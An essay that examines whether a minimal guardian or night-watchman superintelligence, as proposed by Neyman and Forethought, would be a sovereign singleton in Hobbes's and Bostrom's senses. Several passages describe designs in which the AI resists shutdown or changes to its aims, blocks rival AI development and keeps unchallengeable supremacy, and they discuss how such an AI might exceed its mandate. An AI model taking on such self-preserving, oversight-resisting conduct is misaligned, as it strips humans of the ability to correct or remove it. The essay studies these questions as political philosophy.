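# Whether a minimal guardian AI is a sovereign singleton in disguise

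## What a minimal guardian AI would do and what its critics object to

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, stronger than any rival, whose only job is to enforce a short list of rules on everyone. The proposed rules forbid a few grave harms, and in the fullest version they also protect people who want to leave their community. Communities would still decide their own religion, morals and form of government. Proponents often call the system a night watchman, after the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state is the smallest government that can still keep the peace. Critics object that an AI able to enforce even a short list of rules on everyone would hold final power over the world.

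Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a case that shows what a guardian would do. Some conservative Christians, tired of a secular society, found their own community. Their daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, and she wants to leave, but the community will not let her. She goes to a nearby embassy of the world government and asks for a free ticket out, and the next day an aircraft takes her to a community that suits her better. If anyone blocks her way to the embassy, or threatens her family because she is going, the world government burns the city down. Alexander's enforcers are human, but a superhuman AI in their place would do much the same. It would learn that she wants to go, warn the people holding her, and get her out if they ignored the warning.

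### Exit rights, harm floors and mandates

The daughter has an exit right, meaning that somebody will enforce her freedom to leave her community if others try to stop her or punish her for going. Many constitutions promise freedom of movement, but an exit right also requires someone strong enough to make the community let her leave. Alexander calls free movement the least that his world government could enforce, and he expects it to help even people who never use it. If workers in one town can fly at no cost to a better one, the town's factory owners will eventually have to treat them well enough to keep them.

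He also acknowledges that people rarely use the exits they already have. Americans can get a passport cheaply, and they can move between fifty states with quite different laws by driving there and renting a room. Few move for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. So a right to exit mostly protects people in desperate positions and puts some pressure on those who would mistreat them. It will probably not sort a whole population into communities that suit everyone.

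A right to leave does not help a person who cannot use it. A prisoner in a cellar cannot walk to an embassy, and a small child may not know that escape is possible, or may believe that leaving would betray the family. To protect them, a guardian needs a harm floor, which is a minimum of protection, such as no killing, torture or slavery, that no community may go below, whether or not anybody asks for help. Exit rights and harm floors both belong in the guardian's mandate, the written list of what it must and may do. The permissions matter as much as the duties, since a guardian with a duty to stop invasions also needs permission to look for them.

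A framework this minimal is appealing because people can accept it without first agreeing on how to live. Alexander bases his argument for it on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that without a common power people fall into a war of all against all. Even the winners of that war end up worse off than they would have been in peace, so everyone gains from a king who crushes whoever starts a fight. But a king may be a tyrant, and replacing him with another form of government opens up a less violent kind of war, in which Catholics no longer kill Protestants but use the state to ban Protestantism. Liberalism, as Alexander describes it, ends this war too, by forbidding any group to use the state to stamp out another. It works only as long as all sides can see the governing principle as neutral, so that principle can't come from the Bible or Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

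The obvious candidate is the harm principle, which lets people do as they like until they hurt somebody else. Alexander objects that harm can be defined strictly or loosely. Strictly, it means violence and theft. Loosely, it also includes tobacco advertising, giant sodas and anything else that erodes the moral fabric of society, and hardly anyone except the purest libertarians wants to ignore all of these. But once indirect harm counts, everybody can describe what they dislike as harmful, and people return to fighting over whose way of life to ban, with endless arguments about whether home schooling or gay marriage damages society. Alexander's solution is to let each community settle such questions for itself, while a common government manages relations between communities and protects people's freedom to move. Libertarians can then have a town without regulations, conservatives can have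 a town with a shared faith, and leftists can have an escape route for the oppressed.

The common framework itself may not be neutral. Alexander also wants every child to take a class, taught by someone from the world government, about the other communities and how to reach them. Devout parents might well see that class as an attempt to lure their children away, and they are proud of the arrangement only in what he calls his "fantasy". The framework has to take a side on at least one deeply divisive question, namely how far parents may shape a child who might later want to leave.

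### From UniGov to a watchman on every probe

Alexander posted the essay, which has no AI in it, on his blog Slate Star Codex on 7 June 2014. In the essay, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. The colonies write their own charters, and a united government (UniGov) stops them from attacking one another and guarantees free movement between them. Alexander wanted a principled answer to a conflict within liberal politics between leaving individuals alone and admitting that the culture around them affects how their lives go. He offered UniGov as a pure case to compare real societies with, not as a plan, since the world has no empty frontier left. A later essay, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, treats UniGov as a model of a global institution whose only job is to protect the right of exit, although Alexander's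 essay gives it considerably more to do.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed a machine for this sort of job in 2012. His "AI Nanny" was meant to delay runaway growth in machine intelligence until people understood it better.

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) addresses the dangers of the period around the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. Neyman, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, fears that if many people have powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If one country has it, a rival might start a nuclear war to avoid falling behind for good. He therefore suggests that a leading power or a coalition build an ASI with the narrow task of keeping world peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. If this ASI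 detected Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman intends the arrangement to be temporary, to give people time to decide, with much better advice than they have now, whether they want a world government and what kind.

Neyman needs a minimal mandate so that no major power will try to prevent it, whereas Alexander needs a framework that everyone can regard as neutral. Neyman compares the bargaining over the mandate to the making of the US Constitution, when states with opposed interests settled because a wide range of compromises were better than no union. He accepts that the bargain might be ugly, since China could insist on an exception for Taiwan. One of his readers thought the list of duties was already too long for such a deal, arguing that great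 powers would not give up invasion as a last resort or the hard bargaining tactics that Neyman's watchman would also restrict. If that is right, every harm that a designer adds to the list makes it harder to get the agreement that made a short list attractive.

After writing the post, Neyman learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name. One of his readers had independently come up with a "Guardian AI", inspired by Charles Stross's books, in which a powerful AI steps in only to stop anyone from creating other powerful self-improving AIs. The reader thought that a real guardian would probably also have to prevent self-replicating weapons, including bioweapons, and that general peacekeeping would be much harder. Several people reached the design separately, which suggests that it follows fairly directly from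 two beliefs they share: that superhuman AI will make catastrophe easy, and that nobody should yet use it to decide how everyone lives.

The latest version would put the watchman on space probes. It draws on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. A supplement on space governance suggests in passing that every probe sent to settle another star system might have to carry a nightwatchman ASI, so that the colony could not send out its own probes to seize what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), dated 26 August, develops this suggestion into a proposal and notes that the idea predates the supplement.

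A government on Earth can punish an offender after the fact, but Forethought, a research organisation, argues that distances in space are too great for this. If settlers conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours might need millions of years to hear of it and respond, so the enforcer has to be there before the offence. Even if stars prove easy to defend, Forethought does not think the settlers of each one can safely ignore the rest. Some might waste enormous resources racing to claim more territory. A reckless civilisation might find a way to destroy the universe, if physics permits it, and a cruel one might create suffering on an astronomical scale with nobody close enough to intervene.

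The chance of this in any one system could be tiny. But if it were, for illustration, one in a billion, and people settled a hundred billion systems, about a hundred of them would go wrong. The same arithmetic applies to the guardians, so Forethought asks for reliability so high that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, stays well below one. Each guardian would enforce a universal code (respect property, do not destroy the universe, do not create astronomical suffering) and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves.

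Protecting property is the least neutral part of that code. In *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that in the AI 2040 scenario, the wealth people happen to hold when AI arrives becomes permanent claims on galaxies, and that owning more galaxies may mean living far longer. A guardian that protected such claims would make one distribution of ownership permanent, even though it never decided who owns what.

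Only UniGov would clearly get the daughter out. Neyman leaves even individual murders to national governments, so a village that holds a woman against her will is presumably her own country's affair, and one of his readers asked who could intervene when a state brutally oppresses its citizens. Forethought's code does not cover the captivity of one person either, and its watchman would close off one kind of exit, because a probe that posed a threat could leave a star system only with a copy of the watchman on board. AI 2040 comes nearer, with a set of universal rights and an attempt to rule out torture and slavery, though it expects that working out exactly what those words cover will require help from advanced AI. A guardian that secures both an exit right and a harm floor for everyone is therefore something of a composite of Alexander's mandate and Neyman's machine. Much of the trouble comes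 from this combination, because UniGov, unlike the machine, consists of people, and other people could at least in principle overthrow it.

### The objection and the reply

One reader of Neyman's post objected that a worldwide monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism. Another could not see how an AI could be in charge of the world and also have a light touch. The word "sovereign" fits their worry, though neither of them used it. In Hobbes's sense, the sovereign holds final power, and nobody can lawfully judge or overrule it.

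The difference-in-kind reply is that narrow, rule-bound power is different in kind from general rule. A watchman that only keeps the peace does not decide how people live or how to divide up the universe, so it does not rule them. Neyman gives a brief version of this reply when he asks whether creating the watchman would itself amount to lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse. His intuition is that careful design can avoid this, because the watchman's role is "pretty limited". Forethought concedes that its own proposal is a lock-in event, but defends it as perhaps close to the least lock-in that avoids catastrophe. It contrasts the proposal with a "sovereign AI" that makes all the important decisions in each star system. "Sovereign" there means an AI with a wide range of tasks, so an AI with a tiny task could fall outside that description and still be a sovereign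 in Hobbes's sense.

Both sides agree that the watchman would have supremacy, meaning that no one could overrule or defeat it. Neyman expects it to be by far the most capable AI in the world and to preserve that lead, and he describes his design as a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Forethought wants a system of governance in every star system that nobody can challenge. The two sides disagree about whether limiting the watchman's scope, the range of matters on which it acts, would still constrain it much. Critics suspect that a power with supremacy can change its own limits at any time. A more sympathetic reader of Neyman's post compared the watchman to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other nations' sovereignty. This reader doubted that an AI would make commitments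 much firmer or judges much fairer, but thought that an enforcer that does not exploit its position, for instance by using its surveillance for other purposes, might make a real difference.

That hope depends on alignment, the ability to make an AI reliably pursue what its designers intend. Neyman assumes that researchers have basically solved this problem before anyone builds a watchman. One reader called that a massive assumption and added that people who could manage it might do better to build an AI that promotes human flourishing in general. Another doubted that anyone can write rules without loopholes, either for international politics or for an AI. The sovereignty objection applies even if the AI does exactly what its mandate requires, because people would still live under a power they cannot defeat. The reply to that objection, however, fails without alignment, because a written limit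 would not constrain the AI. Forethought accepts this. It would trust no present government with this kind of surveillance, but it expects that engineers will eventually build AI systems with provably narrow remits, and it would probably oppose its own proposal if they cannot.

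## What counts as a singleton and what counts as a sovereign

Eric Neyman calls his night watchman a singleton, but neither he nor Forethought calls a watchman a sovereign. Something can be one without being the other, and the sovereignty objection depends on the difference. The two words are easy to confuse because both suggest someone with nobody above them.

### A singleton that people might hardly notice

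*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as having a single top-level decision-maker with two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The decision-maker could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It might not even be a central body. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their shared values together as one agency. In that broad sense, Forethought's watchmen could together make up one singleton because they would all enforce the same code, even though they would be spread over separate star systems with no central body directing them.

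A guardian must have the power to prevent threats to itself. If an army or rival AI could defeat it, whoever controlled that army or AI could hold people captive, and the guardian could not enforce their exit right. Neyman therefore wants his watchman to block any training run that might produce a comparably powerful ASI, or to audit the new system to make sure it will not work against the peace. The watchman would also keep improving itself so that it could safely allow other people to have stronger AIs, and it would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures agreed in advance. Forethought wants the watchman in each colony to keep a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat everyone else there, and thinks this might require monitoring industrial growth. Neyman also mentions a weaker version that would prevent wars through diplomacy alone.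 That watchman would not be a singleton, but it could not free anyone from a government it failed to persuade.

Control over taxes and territory is harder to judge. A guardian that only kept exits open and stopped torture would control neither, but the actual proposals go further. Neyman's watchman would protect national borders against invasion, and if Singapore bought a claim to a large part of space and sent out probes to settle it, the watchman would stop them. He suggests that it could earn its resources by taking part in the economy, so it would not need to tax anyone. Forethought's watchman might collect taxes and spend them on public goods, such as scientific research or defence against aliens, though the proposal marks this as a "maybe".

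Even the most minimal guardian could do these things if it chose. An AI that can force any government to release a prisoner can presumably also seize that government's revenue, and only its mandate restrains it. Bostrom describes both powers as abilities, so it matters whether an ability counts when its holder will never use it. In ordinary speech it usually does. We say a champion boxer is able to knock out an untrained person even if he never will. But people also say that someone "couldn't" hurt a child, meaning that it is not in their character. If engineers could prove that a guardian would never levy a tax, it would be unable to do so in this second sense, and one might doubt that it had the power.

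Bostrom's own examples favour the plainer reading. He suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in people's daily dealings, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security or handles some other minimal tasks of government. This describes a guardian, twenty years before Neyman's post, and Bostrom offers it as an example of a singleton, so he can hardly have meant that a singleton must actually set taxes and draw borders. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the forum's collaborative glossary, gives the same interpretation, under which a singleton must be capable of effective control but can leave many forms of organisation alone as long as they stay within strict limits.

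Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, rigid and inclined to expand its own powers. This is only mildly encouraging for proponents of a guardian, because he says that some possible singletons would have these faults while others might not, and he gives no method for telling in advance which kind is being built.

A minimal guardian is therefore openly a singleton in his usage, so if a modest mandate hides anything, it must be sovereignty. Either can exist without the other. Hobbes's king makes war and peace with other kings, so he can be sovereign in his own country while the world has no singleton. And a singleton that consisted only of shared values would have no ruler for anyone to obey or depose.

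A guardian that is a singleton already poses a difficulty for a design built around exit, because no one could emigrate from it. Bostrom points out that when a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better ideas may eventually reach it from abroad. None of this would help against a bad singleton. He thinks a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce the danger, which is more or less what Alexander's archipelago does. The daughter in Alexander's story could still leave her village for another community, but she would remain under the guardian.

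### An AI type and a holder of final power

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) sorts advanced AIs into several types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives. Writing about AI uses "sovereign" in this technical sense, which has little to do with Hobbes's.

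Bostrom thinks genies and sovereigns are less different than they look. Engineers could build a sovereign whose only goal was to do what people would have commanded a genie to do, and it would behave much like a genie. Being able to tell a genie to stop is not much of an advantage, because it helps with harmless mistakes, but a genie that had adopted its current command as a final goal would ignore the order. He thinks the types differ mainly in which safety precautions suit them. Engineers can box an oracle, which means sealing it off from the world so that it can only answer questions. A genie is harder to box, but they might still give it what he calls domesticity, for example a goal of keeping some of its effects on the world small. He thinks neither precaution works for a sovereign.

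A guardian fits this scheme badly. It acts without waiting for commands, as a sovereign does, and may have to keep acting for a very long time. But its mandate is a closed list, and its designers rely on something like domesticity to keep it from doing more. Bostrom rules out combining domesticity with a sovereign, but he gives the point only a sentence and may simply mean that an AI with broad objectives cannot also have small ones. In that case, a guardian is not a sovereign in his sense.

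An AI can be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense without having final power over anybody. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for a reading group on the book, notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would be a sovereign AI, and one participant suggested self-driving cars as a present-day example. A superintelligent genie that obeyed a single person might make that person sovereign over everyone else in Hobbes's sense, but the genie would not be a sovereign in Bostrom's.

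Bostrom considers this a real danger of genies and oracles. He sees one advantage in a sovereign, which is that engineers could design it to give no person or group special influence and to resist attempts to corrupt or alter its original agenda. Neyman wants much the same for his watchman, since neither the United States nor China would accept a guardian that the other could capture. But an AI that resists alteration would also resist people who had good reasons to alter it, which is much of what worries critics.

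Two works use related words in other ways. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title for AI agents that keep themselves running without human intervention, perhaps to earn money for their creators. Such an agent would be independent of its operators, but it need not have power over anybody else. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is more useful for thinking about a guardian. It calls an agent autonomous when nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, even if somebody else chose the goals, owns the machine and could switch it off. If the great powers wrote a guardian's entire mandate but kept no authority over how it pursued its goals, the guardian would be autonomous by this definition from the start, however short the mandate.

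### Which of Hobbes's rights a guardian needs

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution", Hobbes lists twelve rights that belong to whatever person or assembly a people has made its sovereign. These rights amount to much more than independence or a long list of tasks, and he treats them as marks by which anyone can tell where sovereign power lies. A guardian that protected only exit rights and a harm floor would need some of them but not others.

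| Hobbes's right of the sovereign | Would a minimal guardian need it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Subjects may not replace the sovereign without its permission | Yes, except through a procedure agreed in advance |
| 2. The sovereign cannot forfeit its power by breaking an agreement | Not as a right, but people might have no way to remove it |
| 3. People who voted against the sovereign must accept it | Yes, because it enforces its rules on everyone |
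| 4. No subject can justly accuse the sovereign of injury | No |
| 5. Subjects may not punish the sovereign | Not as a right, but it would stop people from shutting it down |
| 6. It judges what peace requires, including which doctrines people may teach | It must judge threats, but not doctrines |
| 7. It makes the rules of property | No, though Forethought's version would enforce such rules |
| 8. It decides all legal disputes | Only disputes about its own rules, and a panel might decide even those |
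| 9. It makes war and peace, commands the armed forces and raises money for them | It needs the force, but not necessarily the taxes |
| 10. It chooses ministers, judges and officers | Only whatever agents it uses itself |
| 11. It rewards and punishes | No, if it can prevent harm or free the victims |
| 12. It grants honours and ranks | No |

Several of these answers depend on the version of the guardian. UniGov's compulsory class for children brings it closer to judging doctrines than its name suggests, and its threat to burn down cities is a form of punishment. Neyman's watchman would only disarm an invader, so it has less need to punish anyone.

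The first five rights raise a different problem, because a guardian could have much of what they give a sovereign without claiming them as rights. Hobbes derives these rights from consent. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, people agree to treat everything the sovereign does as their own act, so a subject who complains of injury is complaining about himself. A guardian would not need such an agreement, because it might go on as before even if a court found that it had wronged somebody, newspapers printed the verdict, and everyone agreed with it.

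The short list is also less reassuring by Hobbes's standard. He held that command of the armed forces makes its holder sovereign, even without any other appointment, and that the essential rights of sovereignty can't be divided among different holders. A ruler who gives away the army keeps the right to judge disputes "in vain", because he can't enforce his judgments. If he gives away the power to raise money, he can't maintain the army, and if he lets others control doctrine, he will soon face a rebellion.

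These are practical reasons, and some of them do not apply to a machine. Hobbes's king needs taxes to pay soldiers, and he worries about doctrine because people act on what they believe. A guardian that earned its own resources and ran its own equipment could do without taxes and control over preaching and be no weaker. This makes a narrow guardian more plausible than a narrow king. It also makes the guardian harder to restrain, because a king's subjects have some hold over him through their ability to refuse to pay or fight, and people living under a guardian would have nothing comparable to refuse.

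### Supremacy, scope and discretion

Much of the disagreement about guardians comes from treating power as one quantity, when it has at least three measures: supremacy, scope and discretion. Discretion is the room a power has to choose among outcomes when it acts. A central bank, for example, may have a narrow scope, dealing with little besides money and banks, but it has considerable discretion because it can choose among several interest rates, each of which will help some people and hurt others.

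Here is roughly how a minimal guardian compares with five other cases.

| Case | Supremacy | Scope | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarch | High at home, while the army obeys | Very wide | High |
| UniGov | High, though people could in principle overthrow it | Fairly narrow: peace between colonies, free movement, a class for children | Medium |
| Constitutional court | Low: it has the last word on the law but relies on others for force | Wide, but only when somebody brings a case | Medium |
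| Central bank | Low: a legislature can change its powers | Narrow | Medium to high |
| Minimal guardian | Very high | Narrow | Low if its rules are precise, higher if they are vague |
| Physical barrier | High, if nobody can break it or get round it | Very narrow | None |

Hobbes's chapter helps explain why courts and central banks score low on supremacy. He says the power to coin money is one of the few a sovereign can give away and still protect his subjects, so a modern central bank would not have troubled him much. A constitutional court would have troubled him more, because he counted deciding legal disputes among the essential rights. But a court depends on other people to carry out its rulings, and he thought the right to judge was useless without an army. Proponents who compare a guardian to a court or a central bank have a good case on scope. The comparison fails on supremacy, because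 a government can ignore a court or rewrite a bank's charter, but no government could override a guardian without the guardian's cooperation.

UniGov shows that high supremacy and limited scope can coexist, at least on paper. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes it as able to infringe the sovereignty of the nations under it, but those nations would still run nearly everything, and UniGov would overrule them only on whether someone may leave.

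The barrier is an odd case because a wall is not an agent. Suppose that two countries are separated by mountains that no army can cross. The mountains prevent an invasion as surely as a guardian would, and neither country can override them. But nobody would say that the mountains govern either country, because they affect only one thing and make no choices. Supremacy alone therefore does not make something a ruler, and a proponent can argue that a well-designed guardian would be more like the mountains than like a monarch. However, mountains stop everyone, whereas a guardian needs some judgment even for its simplest task, because it has to tell an invading column from an aid convoy.

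The two sides are arguing about different measures. The sovereignty objection is about supremacy. The guardian has at least as much of it as an absolute monarch, and probably more, because no mutinous army could bring it down. For someone who worries about domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, this matters even if the guardian never interferes. The difference-in-kind reply is about scope and discretion. On those measures the guardian is far from a monarch, who may decide what his subjects worship and whom they marry. Both sides can be partly right. A guardian might hold final power over the whole world and still leave almost all of life alone, though this restraint would not make it any easier to remove.

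Proponents can dispute even the guardian's supremacy. Hobbes's sovereign is one whom nobody can *lawfully* judge or overrule, and the proposals provide for lawful overruling. Neyman would let a consensus of the major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it. Forethought would have its watchmen accept new policies from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote by everyone to add a prohibition. If these procedures worked, the people who could use them would have the final say, and the guardian would be more like their officer than their sovereign. But the procedures would work only as long as the guardian complied, because nobody else would be strong enough to force it to.

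The proponents' case also depends on how the designers word the rules, because a short but vague rule can leave the guardian a lot of discretion even if it never widens its own scope. Neyman's watchman is supposed to prevent underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries. His example is the United States telling Muslim countries to sign a deal or Americans will draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad. Most people would probably agree that this is extortion. It is less obvious whether a threat to withdraw aid or close a market is extortion or ordinary bargaining, and a guardian that had to decide would be settling the terms on which countries deal with one another.

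## The argument that whoever enforces last is sovereign

Neyman's readers voiced the sovereignty objection as a worry, and Hobbes supplies an argument for it. He held that anyone who wants to limit a ruler needs a power strong enough to do the limiting, and that this power then becomes the real ruler. *Part II* of *Leviathan* contains most of what a critic needs to turn the argument on a guardian AI:

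1. Enforcing a rule on everyone takes more power than any coalition of violators has.
2. A limit on that power needs someone to judge whether the enforcer has broken it, and to punish the enforcer if so.
3. Whoever can do that is the real final power, and the question of who limits them comes up again.
4. The chain cannot go on for ever, so it must end in someone whom nobody limits.
5. With a guardian AI, the chain ends in the guardian.

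If all five steps are true, the guardian is a sovereign, however short its mandate. The argument is a reconstruction, since only the first four steps come from Hobbes, who was writing about kings and assemblies.

Hobbes argues that people need a ruler because agreements to keep the peace are worthless unless people are afraid to break them. He writes that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", a line quoted in Pomona College's course notes *Political Philosophy* (2018). In chapter 20 he adds that anyone who finds the sovereign's power too great, and tries to reduce it, must submit to a power able to limit it, "that is to say, to a greater". In chapter 29 he argues that if the sovereign is subject to the laws, there has to be a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, and so on "without end". Hobbes concludes that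 people should accept a sovereign with undivided and unlimited power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* calls astonishing.

A ruler might try to stop the regress by binding himself. Hobbes answers in chapter 26 that a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him was never subject to it, just as a man can release himself from a promise made only to himself. A guardian that could rewrite its own mandate would not be bound by it either. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can build an AI that cannot change its own rules.

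Hobbes also argued on practical grounds that if a country has two final judges, people who dislike one verdict will appeal to the other, and armies will eventually settle the matter. He thought that even a very small limit on the sovereign was dangerous, and gave the example of Athens, which had made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. The law left the Athenians with an enemy almost at their gates. Solon got round it by pretending to be mad and reciting his proposal in verse. A guardian's designers would face the same difficulty, since anything they forbid the guardian to do might one day be the only way to prevent a massacre.

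### How strong the enforcer has to be

The claim that an enforcer must be stronger than any coalition of violators is plausible but weaker than it looks. Hobbes held, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, that people are roughly equal in strength, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. So no human can enforce anything on everyone by his own strength. A king can do it because other people fight for him, and he loses that power if enough of them stop.

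Most law enforcement needs far less power than the argument suggests. Fifty police officers can keep order in a town with a few dozen thieves, even though the townspeople could overpower them if they rose together. This works as long as the thieves are few and the police are stronger than they are. An enforcer can therefore lack supremacy, because it can be stronger than any likely group of violators and still be weaker than everyone combined.

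Neyman and Forethought both want a guardian that nobody can defeat, so their proposals close this gap. A guardian with fewer duties might need less strength, but it is fair to test the rest of the argument on the kind that proponents want.

### Limits that need no higher sovereign

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that a limit on a ruler requires someone above the ruler to punish him. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he attacked a theory that the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had developed from ideas like Hobbes's. Austin held that law consists of the orders of a sovereign, whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Such a sovereign has no legal limits by definition, because to be under one he would have to take orders from another legislator, and then he would not be the sovereign.

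Hart imagines a simple country ruled by a king called Rex, where the courts, officials and citizens all accept a rule that whatever Rex orders is law. Suppose they also accept that no law of his is valid if it banishes native inhabitants or imprisons people without trial. These limits, which are close to a harm floor, are legal ones because the courts will treat any law that breaks them as void. Yet Rex takes orders from no one, and if he tries to pass a forbidden law, he fails to make a law but doesn't disobey anybody.

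Hart distinguishes a duty from what he calls a disability. A cyclist who "cannot" ride on the pavement has a duty to keep off it, and breaks that duty by riding there. Someone who "cannot" make a will without witnesses has no such duty. If he signs one alone, he breaks no law, but the will is invalid. Hart thinks that constitutional limits on a legislature are mostly disabilities. Rex can therefore be supreme, in the sense that his laws override every other law in the country, without being unlimited.

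Proponents of a guardian want this combination. On Hart's model, the mandate would give the guardian no authority over religion, so it would not have to order the guardian to leave religion alone. A decree about worship would have no legal force, and nobody would need to be strong enough to punish the guardian for issuing it.

A follower of Hobbes or Austin can reply that a limited legislature must have an unlimited sovereign behind it. Austin found this sovereign in the electorate. Hart objects that if nearly everyone can vote, most of society habitually obeys itself, which is hardly obedience. People also form an electorate only under existing rules about who may vote and how, so those rules cannot be the electorate's own orders. Even the electorate cannot remove some limits. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, for example, no amendment may take away a state's equal vote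 in the Senate without that state's consent. Someone could still claim that society as a whole has tacitly ordered this limit by not rebelling against it, but Hart thinks that would erase the difference between passing a law and having a revolution.

A critic of the guardian might also cite Hobbes's claim, in chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, that the real legislator is whoever's authority keeps a law in force now, not whoever first made it. On this view, the great powers may write the mandate, but it becomes the guardian's law when they lose the ability to repeal it. Hart rejects Hobbes's claim, using the example of a woman whom an English court convicted in 1944 of telling fortunes, under the Witchcraft Act of 1735. He thinks the Act was still law because English courts accepted a rule that old statutes count until a later one repeals them, not because the Parliament of 1944 had tacitly ordered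 it. So the mandate could remain the great powers' law long after they had lost the strength to change it.

Hart argues convincingly that a legal limit on a ruler does not logically require a second ruler to enforce it. But the limit works in practice because the people who would have to carry out a forbidden order refuse to do so. Rex's attempt to imprison someone without trial fails if the judge will not uphold it and the jailer opens the door. Hart himself says that officials, above all the courts, have to accept the rule. If they stopped accepting it and obeyed Rex, he could imprison anyone without trial.

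In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), Dragu and Polborn point out that an official ordered to violate someone's rights has to guess what the other officials will do. If he alone refuses, he may lose his job while a colleague carries out the order, but the order fails if they all refuse. Dragu and Polborn argue that publicizing human rights laws can help, because every official then knows which orders are illegitimate and that the others know it too.

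Declaring a statute void works well because a statute does nothing until somebody applies it. It would work badly against a guardian, which would act directly, without jailers who could release a prisoner on a court's order. If a guardian demolished a temple without authority, a court could declare the demolition void, but that would not restore the temple. To apply Hart's idea, designers would have to make the guardian treat anything outside its mandate as void, much as Rex's judges treat his forbidden laws. Hart shows that a power limited in this way is coherent, but he doesn't explain how to build one.

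### The people as the last enforcers

John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, addressed who stands at the end of the chain of enforcement. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) he asks who is to judge whether a ruler has betrayed his trust, and answers that the people shall. A ruler holds power in trust for those he governs, and they can take it back if he grossly abuses it. Since no court on earth stands above both sides, the dispute may end in what Locke calls an appeal to heaven, which in practice means that people fight. Locke rejected the idea that people are safer under an absolute ruler, comparing it to taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be devoured by lions. A critic could make the same objection to protecting people from oppressive villages by putting an unbeatable machine over all of them.

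If Locke is right, the chain of enforcers does not have to end in someone with unlimited power, because it can loop. Hobbes considered only chains that stop and chains that go on forever. In a loop, the ruler is stronger than any one subject or small group, and the subjects together are stronger than the ruler. If there are finitely many powers and each is limited by another, at least some of them must form a loop.

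Hobbes thought arrangements like this were a disease. If an assembly raises the money, one man commands the army, and a third body shares in making the laws, he says in chapter 29, the country has three factions instead of a government. He compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side. His fear was reasonable, since he was writing just after a civil war between the English king and Parliament. But many countries have since divided power for long periods without collapsing. The United States, one of Hart's examples of a limited legislature, has done so since the eighteenth century, although it also fought a civil war.

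Locke's view need not move sovereignty from the ruler to the people. In *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, Morris warns that on his own analysis of sovereignty it is hard to see how the people could be sovereign. Locke's case suggests one reason. A population can bring down a government by refusing to work or by filling the streets, but it cannot set a tax rate or try a case by those means. Hobbes equates the power to stop a ruler with the power to rule when he says that whoever limits a power must be "greater". This makes the third premise doubtful, because people who can stop a ruler from doing certain things do not thereby become the final power over everything else.

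The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that Hobbes's own assumptions lead to a similar conclusion. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarises her account of his argument for absolute rule, in which people give up all their rights and stand to the sovereign as slaves to a master. But Hobbes also lets them keep a right to defend themselves, and Zenzinger notes in *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, that this right is almost boundless. A subject who may defend himself has to keep judging whether it is safe to obey. If enough subjects decide that it isn't, the ruler has nobody to carry out his orders. On Hampton's analysis, the regress therefore ends with the subjects, because a ruler holds power only while enough of them support him. He is more like their hired agent than their master, and she thinks Hobbes himself offers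 a contract of this kind as a fallback.

In Hampton's account of how a ruler gets his power, people have settled on a ruler and each must decide whether to submit. In Zenzinger's two-person version, each person most prefers that both submit. The worst outcome is to hold out alone, because the holdout then faces the ruler and the other person together. If both hold out, they return to the war of all against all, which is bad but better than holding out alone. The ruler frightens each person partly with the other's strength. He also needs people willing to catch criminals, though everyone would rather leave that dangerous work to somebody else. According to the Pomona notes, Hobbes puts little effort into explaining how the words of a contract turn into actual force. Hampton's explanation is that the force comes from the choices of many people, who can later choose differently.

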